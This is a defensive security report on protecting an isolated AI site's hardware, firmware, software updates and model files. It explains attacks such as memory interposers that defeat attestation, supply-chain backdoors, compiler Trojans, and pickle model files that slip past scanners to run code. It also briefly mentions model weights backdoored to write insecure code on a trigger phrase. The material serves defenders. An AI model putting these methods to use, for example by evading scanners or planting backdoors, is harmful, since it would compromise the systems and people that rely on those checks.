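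This works only if every step checks a signature. Some of the controllers in Moore's study used checksums that would catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes. TechSpot lists Supermicro, H3C and Dell among the manufacturers with weaknesses at this level. Some of these weaknesses would let someone with an administrator account install a lasting implant or replace the keys used to check signatures.

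Signed firmware can also contain mistakes. Binarly (2026) describes a flawed module that an attacker could use to turn off secure boot. The module was signed under a Microsoft certificate that most PCs trust. Microsoft responded by adding 14 hashes to the list of signed programs that computers should reject. An isolated computer will accept the flawed module as genuine until somebody carries in the updated list. A device should also refuse old versions of its own firmware, because an attacker could otherwise install a properly signed version with a known flaw.

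### Measured boot, with an example

Measured boot blocks nothing. It records what the machine loaded, so that somebody can check later. The record is a single number in a register, usually inside a separate security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). Software can't write a chosen value to the register. It can only add a measurement, and the chip then calculates

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

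where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose each component has a three-digit fingerprint, and we update the old value by multiplying it by 37, adding the fingerprint and keeping the last three digits. Somebody has altered the network card's firmware, changing its fingerprint from 305 to 306.

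| Component | Fingerprint | Register, genuine card | Register, altered card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| Server firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Network card firmware | 305, altered to 306 | 549 | 550 |
| Boot loader | 268 | 581 | 618 |
| Operating system | 731 | 228 | 597 |

The last two components are identical in both cases, but the final value is 597 instead of 228. The final value also depends on the order in which firmware loads, and would have been 840 if the genuine card's firmware had loaded before the server firmware.

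The toy rule is easy to cheat, because an attacker who also replaced the operating system with one whose fingerprint was 362 would bring the register back to 228. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output, and there is no publicly known practical way to find such a match.

A better way to cheat is to alter whatever does the measuring. If the network card's firmware could report its own fingerprint, a malicious version would report the expected value, 305. Something that runs earlier must therefore measure each component, but nothing runs before the first piece of code to measure it.

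### Attestation, and what a matching value proves

A machine that displays its own register proves little, since malware could display any number. Attestation lets another machine, the verifier, check the value in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The security chip signs the challenge and the register values with a private key that never leaves the chip. The server returns this report with a log of the individual measurements.
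3. The verifier checks the signature, and a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks that the report contains the new random number, because otherwise malware could send an old report from before the infection.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for the approved firmware.

In the example, a verifier that expected 228 and received 597 would go through the log and find that the network card's fingerprint was wrong. Malware can't hide the change by editing the log, because the edited entries would no longer add up to the signed value.

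A site is most likely to make mistakes with the reference values. If staff record them from the first server that arrives, and that server already has an implant, every later server with the same implant will pass. The values should come from the manufacturer, or from files that the site has checked independently. An isolated site also needs its own verifier, because it can't use a manufacturer's online service. It must update the reference values with every firmware update, or the verifier will raise an alarm after each one and staff will soon ignore it.

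A match proves only that a device holding a genuine key reported the approved firmware at start-up, which does not cover most of the cases in this section.

| Case | Secure boot | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody rewrites the firmware in a warehouse | Refuses to start it | Reveals a changed value |
| The manufacturer includes an implant in its own signed release | Accepts it | Values match |
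| Signed firmware contains a mistake, as MegaRAC did | Accepts it | Values match, but may reveal an outdated version |
| An attacker changes model weights in memory | No effect | Values still match |

The second row is the most worrying for a defender because attestation shows that the device loaded what the manufacturer signed, which may itself be malicious. If ZBT's routers had supported attestation, they would presumably have passed it. The table also applies only to components that the system measures. Many servers measure the main firmware and the operating system but leave out the management controller, some network cards or the power supplies, so a buyer should ask for a list of the measured components.

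A compromised server could also forward the challenge to a clean one and return the clean server's report. A site can prevent this by recording each server's key on delivery and accepting only that key for that server.

### Roots of trust and what accelerators can attest

This chain of checks begins with the root of trust, which normally consists of a small amount of code that nobody can change after manufacture, a secret unique to the device, and the circuitry that protects both. Attestation can't reveal a fault in the root of trust, because every attestation report depends on it.

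AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into processors and accelerators. Caliptra checks and measures a chip's first firmware before it runs. It then derives a signing key partly from the firmware's hash, so altered firmware gets a different key that doesn't match the approved firmware's certificate. Researchers have tampered with the wires connecting separate TPMs to the main chip on a circuit board, but an attacker can't do this to Caliptra because it is inside the main chip.

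Nvidia's H100 was the first data-centre graphics processor that could attest its firmware as part of confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. Each H100 has its own key and signs a report on its firmware and security settings. Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 accelerators, also requires a main processor with confidential computing (Cyber Security News, 2026). The site therefore also needs a report from the main processor and has to trust that processor's protections.

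An accelerator's signed report doesn't cover the chip's circuits, so it can't reveal a hardware Trojan. It is still useful to a site that has thousands of accelerators and can't take any of them apart, because the verifier can check each accelerator every time that accelerator starts.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Cloud companies use confidential computing to assure customers that even the cloud's own staff cannot read their data. The customer's program runs in a protected area, and the processor attests to what it loaded there before the customer sends anything secret. Anthropic, an AI company, describes using confidential computing to protect users' questions and answers, a model's weights, or both. The main versions for server processors are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

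Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections by gaining access to the memory modules. Wilke and colleagues needed only brief access to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports, though Intel's systems resisted that attack. In 2025, the Battering RAM attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The researchers recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate program as it started, then replayed it while a malicious program was starting, so the processor attested the malicious program as genuine. Keysight (2025) points out that the encryption worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that nobody would tamper with the wires.

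Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Later in 2025, the TEE.fail attack read the traffic of current DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000. Without changing anything in memory, it recovered secret keys from fully updated machines, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers could also use those keys to defeat Nvidia's protections and run AI workloads outside any protected area. A verifier can't tell a report forged with a stolen attestation key from a real one.

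In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack on DDR5 systems. Its interposer costs under $200 and silently discards selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The old data decrypts correctly because the processor wrote it earlier. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) uses the term "freshness" for the missing guarantee that the processor is reading the latest value.

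On Intel TDX, the researchers read another program's protected memory and replaced the start-up measurement that the program shows to a remote customer. An attacker's program could then pass as a trusted one. The researchers needed control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. They demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode, and Intel offers a stricter optional mode.

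Chip companies left out freshness because of its overhead. The standard method keeps a tree of checks over the whole memory and updates it at every write. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2023) calls this impractical for large memories and proposes a design with less overhead that protects the connection between processor and memory. A site can't add this design to servers it already owns.

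The manufacturers maintain that they never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no fix. Intel said of the 2025 attacks that its memory encryption does not protect against replay by someone with physical access. Both replies came before DDRop, but the same exclusion would cover it. The position is consistent, but it is somewhat at odds with the promise to customers that they need not trust the cloud company, whose staff can open the servers.

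An isolated site that owns its servers is better protected than a cloud customer because it controls who enters the building, but its servers are vulnerable before delivery. Someone could fit a memory interposer in a warehouse, and the server might still pass attestation. The attacker would also need control of the server's software, perhaps through a malicious update, so this is an attack for a well-funded state. A site that plans for such an attacker should include the memory slots when it photographs or X-rays each server, even if the server passes attestation.

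## Admitting software updates

Attestation can confirm that a server is running what its manufacturer signed, but staff still have to decide which signed files to accept throughout the life of the equipment. Updates usually install with high privileges on many machines at once, so one malicious update can do more harm than one tampered server.

### Five attacks between the programmer and the customer

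An update begins as source code, the text that programmers write. A build server runs a compiler, which translates the source code into instructions a computer can execute. The supplier signs the resulting file and puts it on a distribution server, where customers download it to install.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems, was made through the project itself. For years a single volunteer maintained the library. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful corrections, and by 2023 had earned enough trust to publish releases. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands through the usual remote-login program. Most of the backdoor was disguised as test data in the public source repository. The script that activated it appeared only in the downloadable source archive,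 which few people compare with the repository. In March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the library and published a warning on 29 March.

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers tampered with the build and left the stored source code clean. They put a program on the server that compiled Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. Whenever the compiler started on Orion, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds began distributing affected versions on 26 March. The attackers removed their program in June, but nobody noticed the backdoor until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools. The American government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

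M.E.Doc is a tax and accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used in 2017. On 27 June that year, attackers used its update system to spread NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It spread from Ukrainian offices into the networks of multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Cisco's investigators found that, for a little over three hours, the update server had redirected visitors to a machine the attackers controlled. ESET later found a backdoor in three earlier updates, the oldest from 14 April, so the attackers had probably also gained access to the supplier's source code or build server.

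In two attacks in 2026, the attackers needed access only to the supplier's distribution system. In one of them, the target was AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program that regularly checks its maker's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. Between April and July, attackers repeatedly changed configuration files on those servers and restored the originals a few minutes later. Any copy of the program that checked the servers during those minutes downloaded a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed periods of tampering, which lasted ten, six and five minutes. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had never before seen a supply-chain attack with such short periods of tampering.

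*AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026) describes how monitoring software caught the AOMEI attack on 28 May at two unrelated customers in different countries. The malicious installer had deleted itself by the time the researchers investigated, so they reconstructed the attack from records of which program had started which. They warned AOMEI in June, and they say the company first blamed someone intercepting the update in transit. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of the intrusion only in July, after the researchers told it exactly what time to look at.

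The attack on cPGuard, a security program for web servers, was much less discreet. On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded eight fake versions within five minutes, and about 2,950 servers ran one of them over roughly the next 70 minutes, according to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026). The fake update copied password hashes and keys and left a hidden way back in. The maker's first notice, *cPGuard security advisory* (OPSSHIELD, 2026), gives example log entries spread over ten hours. Unless those times are only illustrative, some servers kept installing fake versions for longer than Zorz's later account suggests.

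| Attack | Point of entry | Known reach | First malicious release to public warning | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Source | Mostly test versions of Linux systems, no known victims | 34 days | An engineer investigated slow logins |
| SolarWinds | Build | Up to 18,000 customers installed it; attackers went further into about 100 companies and nine US agencies | 262 days | A victim investigated its own break-in |
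| M.E.Doc | Distribution, probably also source or build | More than 12,500 computers in Ukraine by Microsoft's first count, and others in 64 countries | 74 days | Computers stopped working |
| AOMEI | Distribution | Organisations in 11 countries, no total | At least 140 days | Monitoring software at two customers |
| cPGuard | Distribution | About 2,950 servers | Less than a day | The supplier detected it |

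An air gap would have limited the harm in all five cases. The SolarWinds and AOMEI backdoors needed commands from outside, the XZ backdoor needed an incoming connection, and the cPGuard script sent stolen data to a server on the internet. NotPetya arrived through M.E.Doc's regular online update checks, so a site that carried updates in by hand would have received the dormant backdoor but not the destructive program. However, an attacker targeting an isolated site would write an update that works without a connection, as the Stuxnet worm did.

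### What a signature proves, and why SolarWinds passed

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a file. The supplier computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key that only the supplier should have. The customer's computer uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. If anybody changes the file after signing, its hash changes and the check fails.

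A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the file was built from the source code the supplier's programmers wrote, or that the source code is safe. SolarWinds signed Orion after the backdoor had been inserted during compilation, so the signature was genuine and the update passed customers' signature checks. The backdoored release of XZ Utils passed too, because the attacker was an authorised publisher. If somebody has stolen the key, a valid signature doesn't even prove that the supplier signed the file, as happened with the certificates on Stuxnet's drivers.

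Signing would have worked against the AOMEI attackers. The program they targeted compared each download with a checksum, but the checksum was in the same unsigned configuration file that named the download, so anyone who could alter the file could change both. If AOMEI had signed the configuration files with a key kept off its web servers, the program would have rejected the altered ones. The same precaution would probably have stopped the cPGuard attack, in which a stolen key gave access to the update storage.

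Checking a program at installation also can't protect it from later changes. The Hacker News' *New Ted Backdoor Hides Inside Victims' Own HAProxy Builds* (2026) describes attackers who broke into servers at two South Korean organisations and then replaced a widely used traffic-routing program on them. Staff can detect such changes by regularly comparing the hashes of installed programs with those of the versions they approved.

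### Provenance records and SLSA levels

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a component came from and how it was made. For software, the record lists the source version, the build system and the hash of the finished file. The customer can then check how the file was built as well as who signed it. An update built on a programmer's laptop instead of the supplier's build service is suspicious even if its signature is valid.

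SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that Google published in 2021 and an open-source foundation now maintains. It grades how far a customer can trust such a record:

- Build Level 1: a provenance record exists, but it may be easy to forge.
- Build Level 2: a hosted build service creates the record and signs it, so nobody can alter it afterwards without detection.
- Build Level 3: the service also isolates each build from other builds and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own instructions.

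A separate set of levels covers source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change. That would have made the XZ attack harder, because Jia Tan would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer.

Level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder but might not have revealed it. Its isolation protects a build from other builds and from malicious build scripts, but the SolarWinds attackers controlled the build server itself. That server would have recorded the correct source version, signed the record and compiled something else. A buyer should therefore ask both which level the supplier has reached and who can administer the build service.

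### Public logs of releases

A supplier can also enter the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Customers' computers then refuse any file whose hash is not in the log. The Go programming language has used such a log for its packages since 2019, and Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, runs another.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash stands for the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash, and outside observers keep copies of it. To prove that a release is in a log of a billion entries, the supplier needs to send only about 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. An isolated site can carry this proof in with the update and check it offline.

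Logs work well against secret or short-lived releases. If AOMEI's program had required a log entry, the attackers would have had to publish a permanent record of each malicious package, and restoring the original files would not have removed it. The supplier could also have watched the log for releases it had not made. A log would also expose a version made for a single customer, if the supplier or someone else checked the entries. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the company would have logged the infected versions along with the others.

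### Rebuilding the program independently

The most direct way to check a build server is to repeat its work elsewhere. A reproducible build gives the same file, bit for bit, whenever somebody compiles the same source with the same tools. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers record the date, the name of a folder or the order in which the disk listed the files. Programmers have to remove each of these differences. Volunteers working on Debian, a large Linux system, have done so for well over 90% of its packages.

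Once a build is reproducible, several organisations can compile the source on their own machines and compare hashes. This would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because a clean build server given the same source would have produced a different file. SolarWinds now uses a version of this method, building each release in several separate environments.

Rebuilding doesn't help if every builder starts from the same compromised source. Debian compiled XZ Utils from the attacker's release archive, so anyone who repeated that build from the same archive would have produced an identical binary with the same backdoor. A build from the public repository would have lacked the script that activated the backdoor, so its binary would have differed from Debian's. The rebuilder should therefore start from the public repository, which reviewers can read.

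Most suppliers of commercial software won't let customers see the source, but a large buyer can ask for an independent laboratory to rebuild each release from source under a confidentiality agreement. It may be worth making this a condition of purchase for a site's most privileged software, such as accelerator drivers and management-controller firmware. Smaller buyers will have to rely on whatever checks the supplier chooses to pay for.

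### A backdoor that appears in no source code

Independent builders can also share a flaw if they all use the same compiler. Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler could hide a backdoor that nobody would find by reading source code.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the login program's source and adds a secret password when compiling it. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the change. So the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and restores the compiler's original source. Anyone can then read the source of both programs, find nothing wrong, recompile everything and still get the backdoor.

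Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had built a working example at Bell Labs, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox published its code with Thompson's permission. The closest case outside a laboratory is Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that infected the Delphi programming tools, so that every program compiled with them carried the virus. Nobody has publicly documented an attack on a major compiler that follows Thompson's design in full.

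David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, answered with a method called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code s, and write T(s) for the program that a second compiler, T, produces from s. The tester first confirms that A reproduces itself when it compiles s, and then takes three steps:

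1. Compile the source with the second compiler, giving X = T(s).
2. Compile the same source with the result, giving Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will differ from A because T and A generate different machine instructions from the same source. But if T is clean, X does what the source describes, so Y is the file that a clean copy of the compiler would produce from its own source. If A is also clean, Y and A will match. If A contains Thompson's additions, Y won't have them and the files will differ.

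For the test to work, T must be able to compile s, and A must produce the same output every time, or the files will differ for harmless reasons. The computer that runs the test and compares the files must not be compromised. T may have backdoors of its own, as long as none recognises this particular compiler and inserts the same change. Choosing a T from an unrelated developer, or from before A existed, makes such a backdoor unlikely.

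A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and to a Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier research. The test exposed the corruption. Thompson's conclusion is therefore too strong. A tester who wrote neither compiler can still learn a good deal about one of them, because an attacker would have to corrupt both in matching ways to pass the test.

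Another defense is to start with almost no compiled code. In 2023 the GNU Guix project showed that it could build its Linux system's whole collection of software from a starting program of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand. The build still requires trusting the processor and operating system it runs on. Thompson warned that a backdoor below the level of ordinary programs would be even harder to find.

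### How an isolated site can import an update

Few sites will test compilers themselves, but any isolated site can control how updates get in. A sensible procedure is:

1. Staff download the update to a staging area, a small group of computers outside the protected network that hold nothing secret. They check the signature and, where these exist, the provenance record and log proof.
2. They scan the file with several antivirus products, unpack it and compare its contents with the previous version.
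3. They install it on test machines configured like the real ones, and watch what it does.
4. Two people approve it, and each confirms the file's hash separately.
5. A data diode or a write-once disc carries it in. A computer inside checks the hash and signature again, using keys already stored there.
6. Staff install it on a few machines first, and keep the old version and a clean backup ready.

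The scans in the second step catch known malware, but would have missed all five attacks above in their early days. Comparing the contents is more promising, because it should reveal a new executable file in a folder meant for pop-up pictures, as in the AOMEI case, even if no scanner recognises the file.

Test machines are useful only if malware behaves there as it would elsewhere. The SolarWinds backdoor waited up to two weeks before doing anything, and stayed inactive if it found certain security tools or couldn't find SolarWinds' own internet address. A short test on a disconnected computer would have shown nothing. Staff should therefore run the machine for longer, move its clock forward, and connect it to a simulated internet that records every attempted connection. They should also compare the update's speed with the old version's, because a half-second delay exposed the XZ backdoor.

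Because the tampering periods at AOMEI were short, another inexpensive precaution is to download the update again on a later day over a different connection. A program that checked for updates hourly had about a 31 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the three confirmed periods. For a single download at a random time between April and July, the chance was about one in 8,400. If the second copy differs from the first, staff have a reason to stop and a copy of the malicious file that the attackers hoped to leave no trace of.

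Requiring two people to approve an update protects against one who is careless or bribed, but only if both check the update themselves. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the second approval adds delay but no security.

Going back to an old version may not undo what a malicious update did. The corrected cPGuard update removed the known hidden program from customers' servers, but passwords and keys that the attacker had copied still worked until their owners changed them. Staff should therefore restore whole machines from a backup made before the malicious update, and replace every secret those machines held. Before any such incident, they should ask suppliers how to recover any device that blocks older firmware.

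### How long to wait before installing

The site can also wait while other customers install an update first. A delay of *d* days avoids every malicious update that somebody exposes within *d* days of its release, but it also delays the repair of flaws by genuine updates for the same time.

Let *m* be the chance that an update is malicious, and *S(d)* the share of malicious updates that nobody has exposed after *d* days. Let *r* be the chance per day that an attacker uses one of the unrepaired flaws against the site, and *t* the number of days an attacker needs to develop an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, the risk from each update is approximately

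*m* × *S(d)* + *r* × (*d* − *t*)

where the second part counts as zero until *d* exceeds *t*.

There are some real figures for *S(d)*. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), the security engineer William Woodruff listed ten attacks on open-source software. Seven lasted less than a day, one lasted three days, one lasted ten days, and the tenth was XZ Utils. The malicious versions of the AI library LiteLLM in March 2026 also disappeared within hours. Woodruff's ten and the other four attacks in this section make fourteen, of which six were still unexposed after one day, five after a week and three after five weeks.

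The time to exploit, *t*, has fallen sharply. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 32 per cent of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2025 on or before the day the flaws were published. A patch helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI models are good at such comparisons. In August 2025 two researchers, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet, reported that AI could write working exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, at about a dollar each. Current models are much stronger, so a defender should set *t* to zero.

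The next table applies the formula to 100,000 updates, assuming that 100 are malicious and that each day of delay leads to ten successful attacks through unpatched flaws on an internet-connected server, but only 0.2 on an isolated one. These rates are invented, but the shares exposed come from the fourteen attacks.

| Delay | Malicious updates admitted | Flaws exploited, connected | Total, connected | Flaws exploited, isolated | Total, isolated |
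|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 day | 43 | 10 | 53 | 0.2 | 43 |
| 7 days | 36 | 70 | 106 | 1.4 | 37 |
| 14 days | 29 | 140 | 169 | 2.8 | 31 |
| 35 days | 21 | 350 | 371 | 7 | 28 |
| 90 days | 14 | 900 | 914 | 18 | 32 |

The connected server does best with a delay of about a day, and the isolated one with about five weeks. If attackers still needed five days to write an exploit, as in 2023, the connected server could wait three to five days without added risk and bring its total down to 36. Faster exploits have made waiting much riskier for connected machines but have changed little for isolated ones, because an attacker must first get inside.

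The fourteen attacks were all eventually exposed, so the true share of attacks that last for months is probably higher. Delay works best against criminals who want many victims quickly, and poorly against patient attackers. Of the five cases described here, a two-week wait would have avoided only cPGuard. A site that expects attacks from a capable state should use the delay for testing, since waiting alone would not have stopped an attack like SolarWinds.

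Woodruff argues that malicious updates would be discovered even if every customer waited to install them, because security companies scan new open-source releases as soon as they appear. This argument is weaker for commercial software, where the victims' own monitoring exposed both the SolarWinds and the AOMEI attacks. Some customers therefore have to install updates first, and they should be ones with good monitoring.

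The delay before installing updates should also vary within the site. The staging computers handle files from outside and are connected to the internet, so they need patches within a day or so. Internal computers should get patches just as quickly for flaws in software that reads imported files, because malware on removable media can exploit such flaws, as Stuxnet did. Most other internal updates can wait several weeks.

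Attackers may also be getting faster at compromising suppliers. The cPGuard attacker went from a first probe to the fake update in about ten hours. OPSSHIELD attributes such speed to AI tools but hasn't published evidence that this attacker used any, and a skilled person with stolen credentials might have been just as fast.

### What AI has broken in cryptography, and what it has not

Signature checks are reliable only if nobody can forge a signature without the private key. In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several cryptographic methods, ranging from a serious break in an unused scheme to a secret weakness in methods people use every day.

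The clearest break was of HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that such an attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. No production system used HAWK, so the attack did not let anyone forge software updates.

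RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number, and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). The work took ten days and about 30 years of computing time on graphics processors, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That equals roughly 1,100 processors running throughout. Claude adapted existing factoring software and did not find a fundamentally faster method.

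RSA keys in normal use have at least 2,048 bits, and longer keys are much harder to factor. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit number, factored 16 days before RSA-896, at a security level of 74 bits. NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at 112 bits. Each extra bit of security doubles the work, so the 2,048-bit key is a few hundred billion times as hard to factor as the 862-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers such keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

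Keys of 1,024 bits are a more practical worry, because some old devices still rely on them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind cut the cost of forging signatures made with such keys. A site should find any equipment that accepts updates signed with 1,024-bit keys and plan to replace it.

On 2 December, the NSA urged operators and suppliers of American national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They did not name the affected methods or publish the attacks. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's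 post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Specialists disagree about what the unnamed methods are. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common and compact alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His reason is that the NSA's list of methods to look for includes those curves but not RSA or larger curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier rules already preferred larger curves and longer RSA keys. A deadline under those rules was also due on 1 January, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised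 people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

| Method | Position in early December 2026 | What it means for updates |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Seriously weakened and withdrawn | Nothing, because no production system used it |
| RSA, 896 bits | Factored | Reject keys of this length or shorter |
| RSA, 1,024 bits | Forgery has become cheaper | Replace any device that depends on it |
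| RSA, 2,048 bits or more | No public break | Usable for now, with a replacement planned |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Possibly affected by the undisclosed weakness | Replace first |
| ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature | The disclosed and undisclosed findings do not affect it | Move to it |

If the elliptic-curve suspicion is correct, software updates would be at serious risk, because many signing tools and public release logs use 256-bit curves. An attacker who could forge these signatures could make a malicious update appear genuine without stealing a key or breaking into a build server. An isolated site would still have some protection, because the attacker would also have to get the file to its staff. None of the results described here weakens SHA-256 or similar hash functions, so comparing a file's hash with one obtained over a separate channel remains a useful check.

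When suppliers and customers add a new signing key, they also have to remove the old one, because a computer that trusts both will accept a forgery under the old key. During the change, a site can require two valid signatures on each update, one from the old method and one from ML-DSA, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

Devices with a verification method permanently built into the chip are the hardest to change. Hurst suggests asking each supplier, before signing a contract, to show how a device could change the method it uses to verify firmware. If the only way is to replace the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

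## Checking model files, training data and packages for AI systems

A downloaded model can do harm in two unrelated ways. The file may contain code that runs as soon as somebody opens it. Or the file may be safe to open but contain weights that make the model misbehave, for example by writing insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Staff test software updates before installing them because they expect updates to run code, but they may be less careful with a model because it looks more like data.

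Malicious code in a model file and backdoored weights need different checks. A scanner can often find the code because it has a recognisable form, but backdoored weights look like any other numbers. Testing the model's responses might expose bad weights, but by then any malicious code in the file will already have run.

### Files that run code when opened

Many AI libraries save models with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a small program, and loading it starts a simple interpreter that follows the program's instructions to rebuild the original object. Some of these instructions can fetch and run almost any Python function on the computer. A legitimate model file may use them to read weights into memory, but a malicious file can use them to run system commands, and the interpreter does not distinguish between the two. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li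 and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this risk back to 2011.

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, checks pickle files with a scanner called Picklescan, which looks for a list of dangerous functions. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the site that the scanner had not flagged. Each contained code that connected to a fixed internet address and let whoever operated it control the computer that loaded the model.

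The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, which is probably why the scanner missed them. The files were also broken just after the malicious instructions. When ReversingLabs made a similar broken file and scanned it, Picklescan stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function, because it checked that a file was valid before looking for such functions. Pickle's interpreter runs each instruction as it reads it, so it had already run the test code when it reached the broken part.

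Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the unusual format either. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a real attack, but they are still a reason for a site to reject any file that its scanner can't read.

Even a fixed scanner can miss malicious models, because no list of dangerous functions is complete. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used a function missing from the lists, and the other called a listed function indirectly.

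A restricted loader allows only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch's weights-only loader is one example and has been on by default since version 2.6. It is much safer but rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined a sample of 1,426 popular repositories (a repository is a model's page and files) that offered only pickle, and found that 15.4 per cent contained a model it would not load. Some libraries switch it off for this reason, so staff need to check that it is on.

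PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, builds a separate list of approved functions for each AI library from its source code. It loaded 79.8 per cent of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still do harm by combining approved functions.

### Safer formats and signed models

A simpler remedy is a file format that can't contain instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. It stores only the weights. Some models also come with Python files, which a library will run if the user allows it. These files need the same review as any other software. The program that reads the weights may also have bugs that an attacker could exploit with a specially made file, so it needs patches.

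Pickle was still common in March 2025, the latest month for which Kellas and colleagues give figures. Of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9 per cent contained a pickle file. The study gives two figures for the share with only pickle, 21 and 27 per cent. People downloaded pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month. Many other repositories offered both pickle and another format, so a site can often avoid pickle by choosing the other file.

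If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated computer and transfer only the converted file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that developers often ran into errors during conversion and worried that the converted model might behave differently. Staff should therefore give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs.

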